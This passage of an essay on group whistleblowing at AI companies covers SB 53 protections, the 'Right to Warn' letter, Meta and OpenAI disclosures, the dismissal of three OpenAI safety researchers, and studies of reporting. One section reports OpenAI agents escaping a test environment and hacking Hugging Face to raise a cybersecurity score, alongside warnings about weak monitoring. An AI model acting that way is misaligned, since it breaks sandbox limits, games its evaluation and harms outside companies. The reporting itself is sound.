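Ruth has a good case under SB 53. Help with a biological weapon is one of the risks the law lists, and she is clearly responsible for assessing it. She still needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial. The group helps her here, because Lena's expert opinion that three days is too short makes Ruth's belief more reasonable.

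Omar can argue that deciding when to launch is a way of managing risk. If a court disagrees, he has to rely on the general law, which protects him only if he reasonably believed that the company had broken a rule. He could be wrong about the rule and still have protection, but he can't claim to have suspected a violation if he didn't. If he signs a joint letter conceding that the shorter tests are legal, he gives up the argument that he suspected one. The concession doesn't hurt Ruth, because her protection doesn't depend on a violation. Their lawyer should notice this conflict before anyone signs, and Omar may need separate advice.

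Lena has the least protection. She could try to show that she was an employee, which the Institute for Law & AI thinks might work for contractors who serve one company full-time on long contracts. Otherwise she depends on her contract's termination terms. The trade-secret immunity doesn't help her either, because she wasn't reporting a suspected violation of law.

The three would have done better if Ruth alone had signed. Lena could have put her objection to the three-day tests in an ordinary work report to Ruth, which her contract presumably allows. Ruth could then have sent the Attorney General her own account with Lena's assessment attached, and Omar could have stayed out of it unless an investigator came to him. The company might still guess that Lena agreed with Ruth and drop her, but Lena would have given her opinion of the tests only to the people who hired her to give it.

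## What happened when AI company employees spoke as a group?

Ruth, Omar and Lena told the Attorney General something an outsider couldn't have known. Real groups of AI company employees have more often given the public their opinions. The groups that revealed secret information seem to have been small, while the largest groups had hundreds of members and revealed none.

| Group | Members | What they passed on |
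|---|---|---|
| "Right to Warn" letter, June 2024 | 13 | Mostly opinions and demands |
| Complaint to the SEC about OpenAI, 2024 | Not public | Facts about employment agreements |
| Former Microsoft employees, by January 2025 | Not public | Facts about sales to oil companies |
| Meta employees, September 2025 | 4 | Documents about children in virtual reality |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Hundreds | Opinions |
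| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Over 1,200 | Opinions |
| OpenAI employees who warned executives before July 2026 | 2 | Facts about weak monitoring |
| Researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 | 3 | Disputed |

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 people published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Seven signed by name and six anonymously. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous, so OpenAI could not fire any of the named signers.

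Many of them had been colleagues, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, helped to organise them, so they didn't need a service to match them. Two senior researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left the company the month before, and some safety-minded employees saw Sutskever's departure as a setback, according to a New York Times report in the NZ Herald. The group then "rallied in recent days around shared concerns", according to the newspaper, as quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance*. The departures may have prompted several people to act at once.

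The signatories argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024) and that confidentiality agreements silenced the people who knew most about the risks. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. That last request goes further than California's SB 53, which doesn't protect disclosures to the public.

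Apart from the names and the demands, the letter contains almost no facts that weren't already available. Platformer made this criticism the day the letter came out, saying that people who sign such letters fail to connect their general worries to their companies' products and decisions. Platformer preferred a 165-page paper published the same day by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. OpenAI had reportedly fired him that April for leaking.

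The letter's explanation is that the signers' agreements forbade them to say more. This is fair, since people asking for permission to disclose something can hardly disclose it in the same letter. But readers still can't judge how serious the hidden facts are, so someone already worried about AI could take the letter as confirmation, and a sceptic could take it as another warning without evidence.

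The one specific complaint came from Kokotajlo, who told the New York Times that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Two months later, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022, before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Warren and Trahan say that Microsoft reversed its denial after a former OpenAI employee's report. Kokotajlo's complaint seems to have been right about the main point. The 12 other signatures did little to establish this, and it mattered more that his claim was specific enough for Microsoft to check and then admit.

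OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record and that rigorous debate was crucial. It also created a hotline for anonymous concerns. The letter didn't cause OpenAI's decision to remove some of the harsher terms from its agreements. The company had already said it would do so after the news site Vox reported on the text of actual contracts in May.

### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

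OpenAI insiders also complained to the SEC about the agreements, alleging "illegally restrictive non-disclosure agreements", according to Senator Grassley's letter to Altman (Grassley, 2024). The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the whistleblowers said the agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before passing confidential information to federal authorities.

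The complainants stayed anonymous, and it isn't clear whether any of them had signed the "Right to Warn" letter. Their choice of subject protected them well, because so many people at OpenAI had seen these agreements that the contents revealed very little about who had complained. The SEC could also check the claims by reading the contracts. Few disclosures about AI safety would have both advantages.

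OpenAI said that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Five senators, led by Brian Schatz, wrote to Altman that summer. They asked about the agreements and about a separate warning from employees that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its latest model, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. Grassley told Altman he was concerned that the agreements might be stopping staff from talking to regulators, and the following May he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The complaint probably helped persuade him, though he had campaigned against restrictive agreements for more than a decade. It is hard to tell what the complaint achieved at the SEC, because the agency usually keeps its investigations private.

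### Microsoft's oil customers and Meta's headsets

According to TIME, the former Microsoft employees whom Psst represents disclosed that the company was pitching its AI to oil companies while promoting the technology as a way to decarbonise the economy. They disclosed facts, although the conduct they described was probably legal. Microsoft's climate claims were already public, but the employees added information about what it was telling oil producers.

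TIME doesn't name the former Microsoft employees or say how many there were, and it doesn't report how Microsoft responded or whether its sales changed. The Safe hadn't opened yet, so it can't have matched them. Their lawyer, Gibson, says that speaking as a group hid their identities, but this case is a weak test of that because Microsoft couldn't dismiss people who had already left. Its main options were to sue them or damage their reputations.

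The Meta group also disclosed facts and had documents to support them. In September 2025 the Washington Post reported that two current and two former employees had given Congress internal records about children's safety in virtual reality. All four had help from Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit that provides lawyers. It isn't clear how they first found each other, but they count as a group because they shared a representative and a recipient.

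They alleged that Meta had discouraged its researchers from documenting harm to children who used its headsets. Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher, described an interview with a family in Germany in which a teenage boy said that adults had sexually propositioned his brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said a supervisor then told the researchers to delete the recording and their notes. The Post also reported that Meta's guidance suggested avoiding words like "illegal" in the findings and involving lawyers in sensitive research so that legal privilege would cover it. A company can use privilege to withhold evidence, just as a group of whistleblowers can use it to protect its plans.

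Meta said the documents were a few examples that the group had stitched together to fit a false narrative, and that the company had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including the safety of young people, since the start of 2022. It also pointed out that privacy rules require companies to delete information about children under 13 if they collected it without a parent's consent. Both sides could be right about the German interview, because a deletion can comply with privacy law and still destroy evidence of harm. The other documents matter more, because privacy law is a much less convincing explanation if they show researchers avoiding the subject in many projects.

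Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, another former Meta researcher, testified to a Senate subcommittee that month, while the current employees did not appear publicly. As with the "Right to Warn" letter, former employees answered questions in public on behalf of current ones, but here the senators also had documents to ask about.

### Two letters that revealed no wrongdoing

In February 2026, several hundred employees of Google and OpenAI signed *We Will Not Be Divided*. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight, and the government was pressuring it to give in. The signers asked their own companies to refuse too. They argued that the government could divide the companies only if employees at each one didn't know where the others stood.

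That is close to the reasoning behind an escrow, but the hidden information was different. Everyone already knew what the military wanted. Employees of one company didn't know how many people at the other would object, and a public count could show them this without anyone revealing a secret.

The organisers verified that signers worked where they said they did, so that readers could trust the number of signatures. The 13 people behind "Right to Warn" could have vouched for each other, but organisers of a letter with hundreds of signatures don't know most of the people who sign. The organisers also let people sign anonymously and deleted the personal data they had collected.

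Suppose Ruth wants to sign such a letter anonymously. The organisers need to confirm that she works at the company and hasn't already signed. They could send a link to her work email address, but the company's mail server would record that she received it. She could instead send a photograph of her badge from a private account, which avoids the company's systems but gives the organisers her face and name. In both cases, she depends on the organisers to keep the information safe until they delete it.

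Deletion protects her from a later court order or break-in, but it also means that nobody can audit the signatures afterwards. If a journalist suspects that some are fake, the organisers can describe their procedure but can't repeat it. This is a reasonable trade for a statement of opinion, because ten false signatures among several hundred would hardly change what the letter shows. A letter whose signatories wrote "we saw the company skip this test" would need more care. One false witness could discredit it, and the organisers would have to keep some way of reaching the real ones.

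Readers also learn less from anonymous signatures. They can't see whether a signer builds the models or sells advertising, and they can't ask the signer a follow-up question.

OpenAI later reached its own agreement with the military. In March Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics hardware, resigned over it. She objected to "surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight" and to weapons that could kill without human authorisation, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI hardware leader resigns over concerns about surveillance of Americans* (2026). The article also reports that Altman had by then walked back some of what OpenAI had discussed with the military. OpenAI was under pressure to do so from wider public criticism as well as the letter, so it is hard to say how much difference the letter made.

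More than 1,200 employees at leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the other letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They urged the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the signers said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone.

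OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, so signing it was very different from whistleblowing. An OpenAI employee who signed was agreeing with management's public position and had little reason to fear retaliation. The signatures show broad support, but they don't show that anyone was willing to take a risk, and the government can't learn anything from them about a particular model or decision. A sceptic could add that a company gives up little by endorsing limits that will bind it only if its competitors accept them too.

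Some signers went further than the letter. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared the coming "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. This too was an opinion, though an expert one. The main objection to the letter was also about policy, as American companies and officials worry that China will take the lead if they alone slow down.

Axios calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma. If that is right, a promise to slow down together wouldn't hold, and the letter's request to governments for a framework makes sense. But if each company would prefer to slow down as long as the others did, the situation is closer to a stag hunt, and a letter showing how many people agree could help by itself.

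### Warnings at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a closed testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed. The New York Times, which saw the messages, reported this on 29 September, and *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes its report.

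This is the clearest disclosure of fact by more than one insider in the dispute. The two employees wrote the emails before the breach, so hindsight didn't shape them, and the newspaper didn't have to rely on anyone's memory. The reporters didn't name the employees, who weren't authorised to speak publicly. It is unclear whether the two planned their warnings together. If they wrote separately and only later spoke to the same newspaper, they may not have been a group.

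Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, concludes that the company's management should be replaced. The emails alone can't support that, because large companies receive many warnings and most don't come true. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a month later, OpenAI said its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident. Engineers built those monitors after the breach, which gave them an advantage in spotting it, but the result is still a better reason to take the emails seriously. It suggests that the two employees had identified a problem that OpenAI could have fixed.

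Five people told Reuters that other employees had warned OpenAI's leaders and board about a different security problem even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. These employees thought outsiders, including foreign governments, could too easily obtain sensitive information about the company's technology (*OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, carried by Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Such risks give OpenAI a real reason to control its secrets, which makes the dismissals that autumn harder to judge.

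### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent AI evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. She had also coined the term "pacing", which *Pacing the Frontier* made popular.

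Each of them says that OpenAI gave a different reason.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies of the time |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Board members and executives knew about the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
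| Wang | She opened an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported the mistake within minutes |

Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason only in conversation, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*).

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes a 9 October statement in which OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about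 safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it hasn't published the details.

Later reports were more specific. According to a Wall Street Journal story, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

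Disappearing messages delete themselves after a set time. Many careful people use them, including people with nothing to hide from their employer, so their use is weak evidence of a leak. But it also leaves the researchers without a record that could clear them. The reported phone checks matter to other groups too, because encryption protects a message while it travels between two phones but doesn't stop an employer who can look at one of the phones from reading it.

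### The joint letter

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They deny being the source of an article in The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their own effort to get several companies to agree on limits to such designs. They also mention a rumour about a memo to the board, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

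Much of the letter is about how the dismissals affected the employees who remained. The three write that OpenAI was making up its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, because nothing like it had happened before. If conduct that was normal one month can end a career the next, other employees have to guess what they may say to an outside expert. Wang warned staff on social media that they "could be next, without being told why".

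They make three recommendations. OpenAI should keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, with access like an employee's. It should keep its models monitorable, meaning people can still read a model's written reasoning and catch bad behaviour. It should also confirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, with clear rules for working with other safety organisations.

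The letter reveals some things about how OpenAI treated the people who wrote it, but very little about a hidden danger. It says that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, which OpenAI's chief scientist had already said in public. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own documentation for its GPT-6 Astra model also says the model is harder to monitor. The joint letter therefore discloses less than the two employees' emails.

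The letter's strongest point is that if OpenAI had clear rules for talking to METR, it could publish them without revealing secrets or discussing any individual. The weakest part is the appeal to good faith. The three say they acted within the norms of the time, but colleagues can follow a norm that breaks a written policy, and outsiders haven't seen the policy or the messages.

Koch and his co-authors take the researchers' side in their article. They point out that Altman had called employee-like access for independent evaluators "a great idea" on 12 September, less than three weeks before the dismissals. Koch and one of the co-authors, Psst's Amber Scorah, help AI whistleblowers for a living, so they aren't neutral. The timing is awkward for OpenAI, but it doesn't show whether the three really broke the rules that month.

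### What Congress asked

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, was already pressing OpenAI about its security. In August he led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents. On 2 September he told OpenAI that its answer was "insufficient" because the company hadn't released the logs he had asked for, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026).

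On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman about what they called the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. The members also brought up the two employees' earlier warnings, which OpenAI had left out of its August reply to Casar.

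The lawmakers asked OpenAI to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. No reply seems to have become public by early December. The letter had no legal force, and the lawmakers couldn't issue a subpoena on their own because Democrats were then in the minority in the House.

### Were the three researchers whistleblowers?

People disagree about whether the three fired OpenAI employees were whistleblowers, and the available facts don't settle it. The House Democrats called them "apparent whistleblowers", but the joint letter never uses the word "whistleblower". The three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). OpenAI says they mishandled information.

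The three have good reason to avoid calling themselves whistleblowers. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate and had made Korbak the contact. If he told METR only what OpenAI wanted it to know, he was doing his job and made no disclosure for the company to punish. If he went further to reveal a danger, he may have been a whistleblower, but he would also have done roughly what OpenAI accuses him of. His best defence is therefore that he was doing his job, which would mean he wasn't a whistleblower. The same goes for Balesni, who says that senior people supported his talks with other companies. Wang says she didn't disclose anything to an outsider.

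The dismissals could still have been retaliation. A company can punish someone for raising concerns internally, or because it wrongly believes that they leaked. If the three are telling the truth about The Information's article, they may be like the innocent colleagues who come under suspicion when an employer works out who had access to a published fact. Even if the dismissals were retaliation, the law might not help the three much, because METR and Redwood Research aren't among the recipients that SB 53 lists.

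It is also unclear whether they were a group before OpenAI dismissed them. They knew each other well and had started a research paper on monitoring together before they joined the company. But they describe three separate pieces of work and three different reasons for dismissal. They clearly acted as a group only after the dismissals, when they wrote the letter.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who talked to outside experts, but it is too early to call them whistleblowers. OpenAI could help clarify this by showing which policy each person broke and what information left the company. If the details are too sensitive to publish, it could share them with an independent reviewer. METR and Greenblatt could also say whether they received anything they shouldn't have.

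### A researcher who left alone

A few weeks before those dismissals, a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic and spoke out as an individual. Coxon said the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", a senior colleague publicly agreed, and the warning reached Congress (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*).

Coxon's claim is partly a factual one about what colleagues believe, which an insider is well placed to know. But it wasn't much of a secret, because in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that AI could pose a risk of extinction. The senior colleague's agreement makes it more credible that such fears are common inside Anthropic, but one person publicly agreeing with another isn't group whistleblowing unless they planned it. Neither had to reveal how Anthropic tests its models or what the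 tests found.

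## Do group reports fare better than lone ones?

A group report could do better than a lone one in three ways: more people might be willing to make it, it might be more likely to lead to action, and the people who make it might be punished less. Researchers have studied willingness to report fairly well, but mostly in studies where people could not report jointly. There is very little evidence on whether group reports lead to more action or less punishment.

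In *Whistleblower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) found in a laboratory experiment that protecting whistleblowers led to more reports of misbehaviour, but not to the improvements in detection and deterrence that their theory had predicted. A matching service could have the same weakness if it led more employees to report but nobody acted on their reports.

### How whistleblowers usually fare

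For a rough baseline, Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, a US nonprofit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, a range that allows for cases where the facts are unclear. Four received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%.

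Only four of the 30, or 13%, sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two of them later lost it.

These are famous cases in which somebody eventually listened, so they don't represent whistleblowers in general. Beri and Baker think the figure for anonymity is low partly because a named person makes a better news story. The figure for retaliation could be too high or too low. A dismissal can help to make a case famous, which would push the figure up, but the list leaves out people whose employers frightened them into giving up, which would push it down. The sample is also small. Even if it were representative, retaliation in 57% of 30 cases would be consistent with a true rate between about 39% and 73%.

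A British study has roughly the opposite bias. Vandekerckhove and Phillips (2017), in *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, analysed notes on 868 people who had raised a concern at work and called an advice line in 2009 or 2010. People whose first report had solved the problem had little reason to call. More than half of the callers (484) had raised their concern at least twice, and 142 at least three times. About 90% first went to someone inside the organisation, usually their line manager. Of the 22 people who made a fourth attempt, half went outside. Vandekerckhove and Phillips suggest that people look for a more independent recipient each time, rather than simply switching from internal to external reporting.

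Who receives a report seems to matter a great deal. The table shows how often callers said their first report had stopped the wrongdoing or led to an investigation they trusted.

| Who received the first report | Reports with a known effect | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Line manager | 349 | 11% |
| Higher management | 153 | 20% |
| Internal specialist, such as audit or compliance | 21 | 38% |
| Regulator | 19 | 53% |
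| Other outside body | 14 | 64% |

Five engineers who complain to their line manager may therefore achieve less than one who goes to a regulator. The figures don't prove this, because people may take only their best-supported concerns to a regulator, and the numbers for outside recipients are small. A trade union is the closest thing to a collective channel in the study, but the effect is known for only nine of the first and second reports to unions. One of the nine had a good result, but nine reports are too few to tell whether unions help.

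Of the 331 callers who described how management responded to their first report, 29% had lost their jobs, 64% had suffered a lesser reprisal and 7% had received support. If none of the other callers suffered any reprisal, the rate of retaliation was about 35%, well below Beri and Baker's. Neither study separates people who reported alone from those who reported with others, so their figures are a baseline for whistleblowers in general, some of whom may have reported with colleagues.

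### Loyal colleagues help, unless one of them is the wrongdoer

Employees with supportive colleagues may be more willing to report wrongdoing, but less willing to report one of those colleagues. Bergemann and Aven (2023), in *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation*, looked for both effects in a 2010 survey of US federal employees. About 9% of the 42,020 respondents had seen or obtained direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity in the previous year. Bergemann and Aven analysed the answers of 2,901 who knew of wrongdoing by another government employee. Of these, 54% had told someone with the authority to act, such as a supervisor or an inspector general.

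The survey measured workgroup cohesion by asking people how far they agreed that "a spirit of cooperation and teamwork exists in my work unit". Bergemann and Aven then estimated how likely people at each end of the five-point scale were to report.

| Who did wrong | Reporting in the least cohesive workgroups | In the most cohesive |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in the same workgroup | 61% | 48% |
| Someone outside it | 42% | 59% |

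Bergemann and Aven attribute the result in the first row to loyalty. Members of a close team may see reporting a colleague as a betrayal, and may want to protect the team's reputation. In a team full of rivals, some people may report a colleague out of revenge. When the wrongdoer is an outsider, loyal colleagues are likely to vouch for the whistleblower and object if anyone punishes her. Close teams may also be more hostile to outsiders. These explanations come from earlier research, and the survey is stronger evidence for the pattern than for the reasons behind it.

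Both effects are sizeable, but they almost cancel out. About half of the wrongdoing involved a member of the same workgroup, so going from the least to the most cohesive teams would raise overall reporting only from about 52% to 53%. An employer that made its teams friendlier would get different reports, but not many more of them.

People described their teams after they had decided whether to report, so someone who had reported a teammate might have found the team less friendly because of it. To check for this, Bergemann and Aven repeated the analysis without people who had met with displeasure or reprisals after reporting, and again with only the whistleblowers whose names had stayed secret, and found the same pattern both times.

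The survey also asked everyone how likely they would be to report various people in future. The 33,755 people who answered showed the same pattern, but their answers differed between the least and most cohesive teams by less than a tenth of the usual spread in one person's answers. Bergemann and Aven also ran an experiment in which 294 US workers read about either a close team or a divided one, and about a wrongdoer inside or outside it. Their intentions followed the same pattern, with stronger evidence for wrongdoers inside the team. Because Bergemann and Aven assigned the stories at random, cohesion must have caused the difference in intentions, at least for an imaginary workplace.

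Suppose Ruth works on a close-knit safety team and discovers that the managers of a product launch hid a failed test. Her teammates will probably support her, and some may join her. If her own team had skipped a test instead, the same closeness could keep all of them quiet. A matching service would help her more in the second case, because it could connect her with someone like Omar, who works elsewhere and owes her team no loyalty.

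### When somebody else could speak up

A second witness can also give people an excuse to stay silent. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and Choo, Grimm and colleagues tested it in *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility* (2019) with a version of the ultimatum game. In the standard game, one player proposes how to divide a pot of money, and both players get nothing if the other rejects the offer. This version had several other players, and only one or two of them, the insiders, knew how big the pot was. An insider could pay to reveal its size to the outsiders.

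An insider had a selfish reason to reveal the size of a small pot, because the outsiders might otherwise reject a reasonable offer that looked stingy. An insider who revealed that the pot was large could only be doing so for the outsiders' sake.

When only one insider could speak up, close to 60% did, whatever the size of the pot. When a second insider could also speak up, the share fell to 20% if the pot was large but didn't fall if it was small.

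A single insider reveals the truth to outsiders 60% of the time, but two insiders who decide independently and each speak up 20% of the time reveal it only 36% of the time. Adding a witness therefore makes the truth less likely to come out. When speaking is also in the insiders' own interest, two of them reveal the truth about 84% of the time. An engineer who worries about a danger to the public is closer to the first case, since she has little to gain personally from a warning. This is an argument for rewards, which would give her a reason to speak even if she thought a colleague might do it.

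The game leaves out most of the ways a whistleblower benefits when others report too. The insiders had no employer to fear, and one report was enough to reveal the truth, so a second added nothing. At work, a second account may persuade a regulator to investigate. If there were only two witnesses, an escrow that required reports from both would also put each in the position where insiders spoke up most.

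No published experiment seems to have given some employees a reporting escrow, withheld it from others and compared how many reported. The survey of garment workers in Bangladesh did assign people at random, but it tested the effect of letting them deny an answer, not the effect of reporting with others. Callisto's figures can't show whether an escrow increases reporting, because universities chose whether to adopt it, and those that did may already have taken sexual assault more seriously than the rest.

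Joint reporting is largely missing from the wider research too. In *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 studies of what makes people intend to blow the whistle and sorted the findings into 119 themes. These include the presence of bystanders, group cohesion and social support, but not the chance to report with someone else. More than half of the studies asked people what they would do in an imaginary situation, where it is easy to say they would report.

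### Comparing what happens afterwards

No studies seem to compare similar lone and group reports and measure what happened next. In *What Happens After Whistleblowing?*, Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues (2025) reviewed 34 studies of the aftermath. They discuss influences such as the whistleblower's age, education and pay, the wrongdoer's power, the seriousness of the wrongdoing and the hostility of colleagues and managers, but not the number of people who reported. Nearly all the studies covered only the whistleblower's side, and 26 of the 34 included participants from the United States.

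The review does contain some indirect evidence. Several studies found more retaliation where colleagues and managers were hostile, so having at least one ally at work might help. Outside allies may be a poor substitute, since in one of the studies, support from government agencies and nonprofits didn't noticeably reduce bullying by colleagues. A service like Psst can't make Ruth's colleagues speak to her, but if it introduces her to Omar, she may have an ally at work as well as a lawyer.

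Colleagues can punish a whistleblower without encouragement from management. In *Who Gets Stitches?*, Sommerfeldt (2021) asked people to imagine installing a sprinkler system with three other employees of a landscaping company. One of the three commits misconduct, another reports it, and the offender has to leave. Participants were less willing to cooperate with the whistleblower than with the colleague who had reported nothing, and less willing still if the company had paid the whistleblower a $300 reward. When they didn't know which colleague had reported, the reward made no difference, but they became wary of both remaining colleagues.

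Secrecy can therefore protect a whistleblower but harm innocent colleagues, even if the employer never looks for the source. Sommerfeldt didn't test a team in which several people had reported. Two known whistleblowers would at least have each other to work with, but they might also split the team.

Lone and group reports are hard to compare fairly, even with many real examples of each, because they tend to be about different problems. Serious wrongdoing often has more witnesses, so a group is more likely to report it.

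Suppose that reporting in a group makes no difference to how authorities or employers respond. There are 100 reports about serious problems, half of them from groups, and 100 about minor problems, a tenth of them from groups. The authorities act on 60% of the serious reports and 20% of the minor ones. Employers retaliate against 70% of the people who report serious problems and 30% of those who report minor ones.

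| | Group reports | Lone reports |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 60 | 140 |
| Share about serious problems | 83% | 36% |
| Authorities act | 53% | 34% |
| Employer retaliates | 63% | 44% |

The whole difference between the two columns comes from the seriousness of the problems, so it would be wrong to conclude that reporting as a group is more effective or more dangerous. The assumption about retaliation is realistic, since several of the studies that Edirisinghe and colleagues reviewed found that whistleblowers suffer more of it when the wrongdoing is serious.

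Strong cases also attract partners. Ruth will find it easier to recruit Omar, and to find a lawyer willing to represent them both, if she has the test log than if she has only heard a rumour. If their report then succeeds, the main reason may be the log rather than the fact that they reported together. Other people may also join only once a case is going well, so a success that began with one person can look like a group's.

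Groups that break up cause the opposite problem. If the company threatens Omar and he withdraws, a researcher who counts signatures will record Ruth as a lone whistleblower. Her case will then make lone reporting look worse and group reporting look safer, even though the threat worked against a group. Gibson's impression that groups tend to fare better has the same weakness, because a lawyer mostly meets groups that stayed together long enough to need one.

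A good study would compare lone and group reports about equally serious problems, with similar evidence, made to the same kind of recipient. It would also need far more cases than Beri and Baker had. If retaliation followed 60% of lone reports and 45% of group reports, it would need about 170 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### The aides who reported Ken Paxton

A case from Texas shows how reporting as a group does and doesn't protect employees, though a single case can't settle the question. On 30 September 2020, seven senior aides to the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, went to the FBI and accused him of bribery and of abusing his office to help Nate Paul, a property developer who had donated to his campaign. An eighth, David Maxwell, who ran the office's law enforcement division, also reported him. Paxton denied wrongdoing.

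The aides had seen different parts of the alleged scheme. Ryan Vassar dealt with a request for confidential records about an FBI search of Paul's properties. Darren McCarty handled a lawsuit between Paul and a charity, and Ryan Bangert worked on a legal opinion about foreclosure sales. Maxwell and Mark Penley resisted pressure to investigate Paul's complaints about the search. On its own, each request might have looked like an odd favour. In late September the aides compared what they knew, after learning that an outside lawyer Paxton had hired was obtaining subpoenas that seemed to serve Paul's interests.

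The day after going to the FBI, the seven told the office's head of human resources in a signed letter what they had done. This gave up any chance of anonymity, though they would have been easy to identify anyway, as senior officials who had worked directly on Paul's affairs. The letter also made it very hard for the office to claim later that it hadn't known who reported.

Reporting together didn't save the eight employees' jobs. Within two months, three had resigned and the office had dismissed the other five. Paxton's office was willing to lose most of its senior leadership at once, even though employers are supposed to find it too damaging or embarrassing to punish a large group. Their high rank didn't help either, which fits the British evidence. Among callers to the advice line who described management's response to a first report, 35% of managers had lost their jobs, compared with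 23% of unskilled workers.

Reporting together made the eight aides' accusation against Paxton harder to dismiss, because it would have been easier to portray one of them as a disgruntled employee than all eight. Paxton called them "rogue employees", but he had appointed them himself, and most shared his politics.

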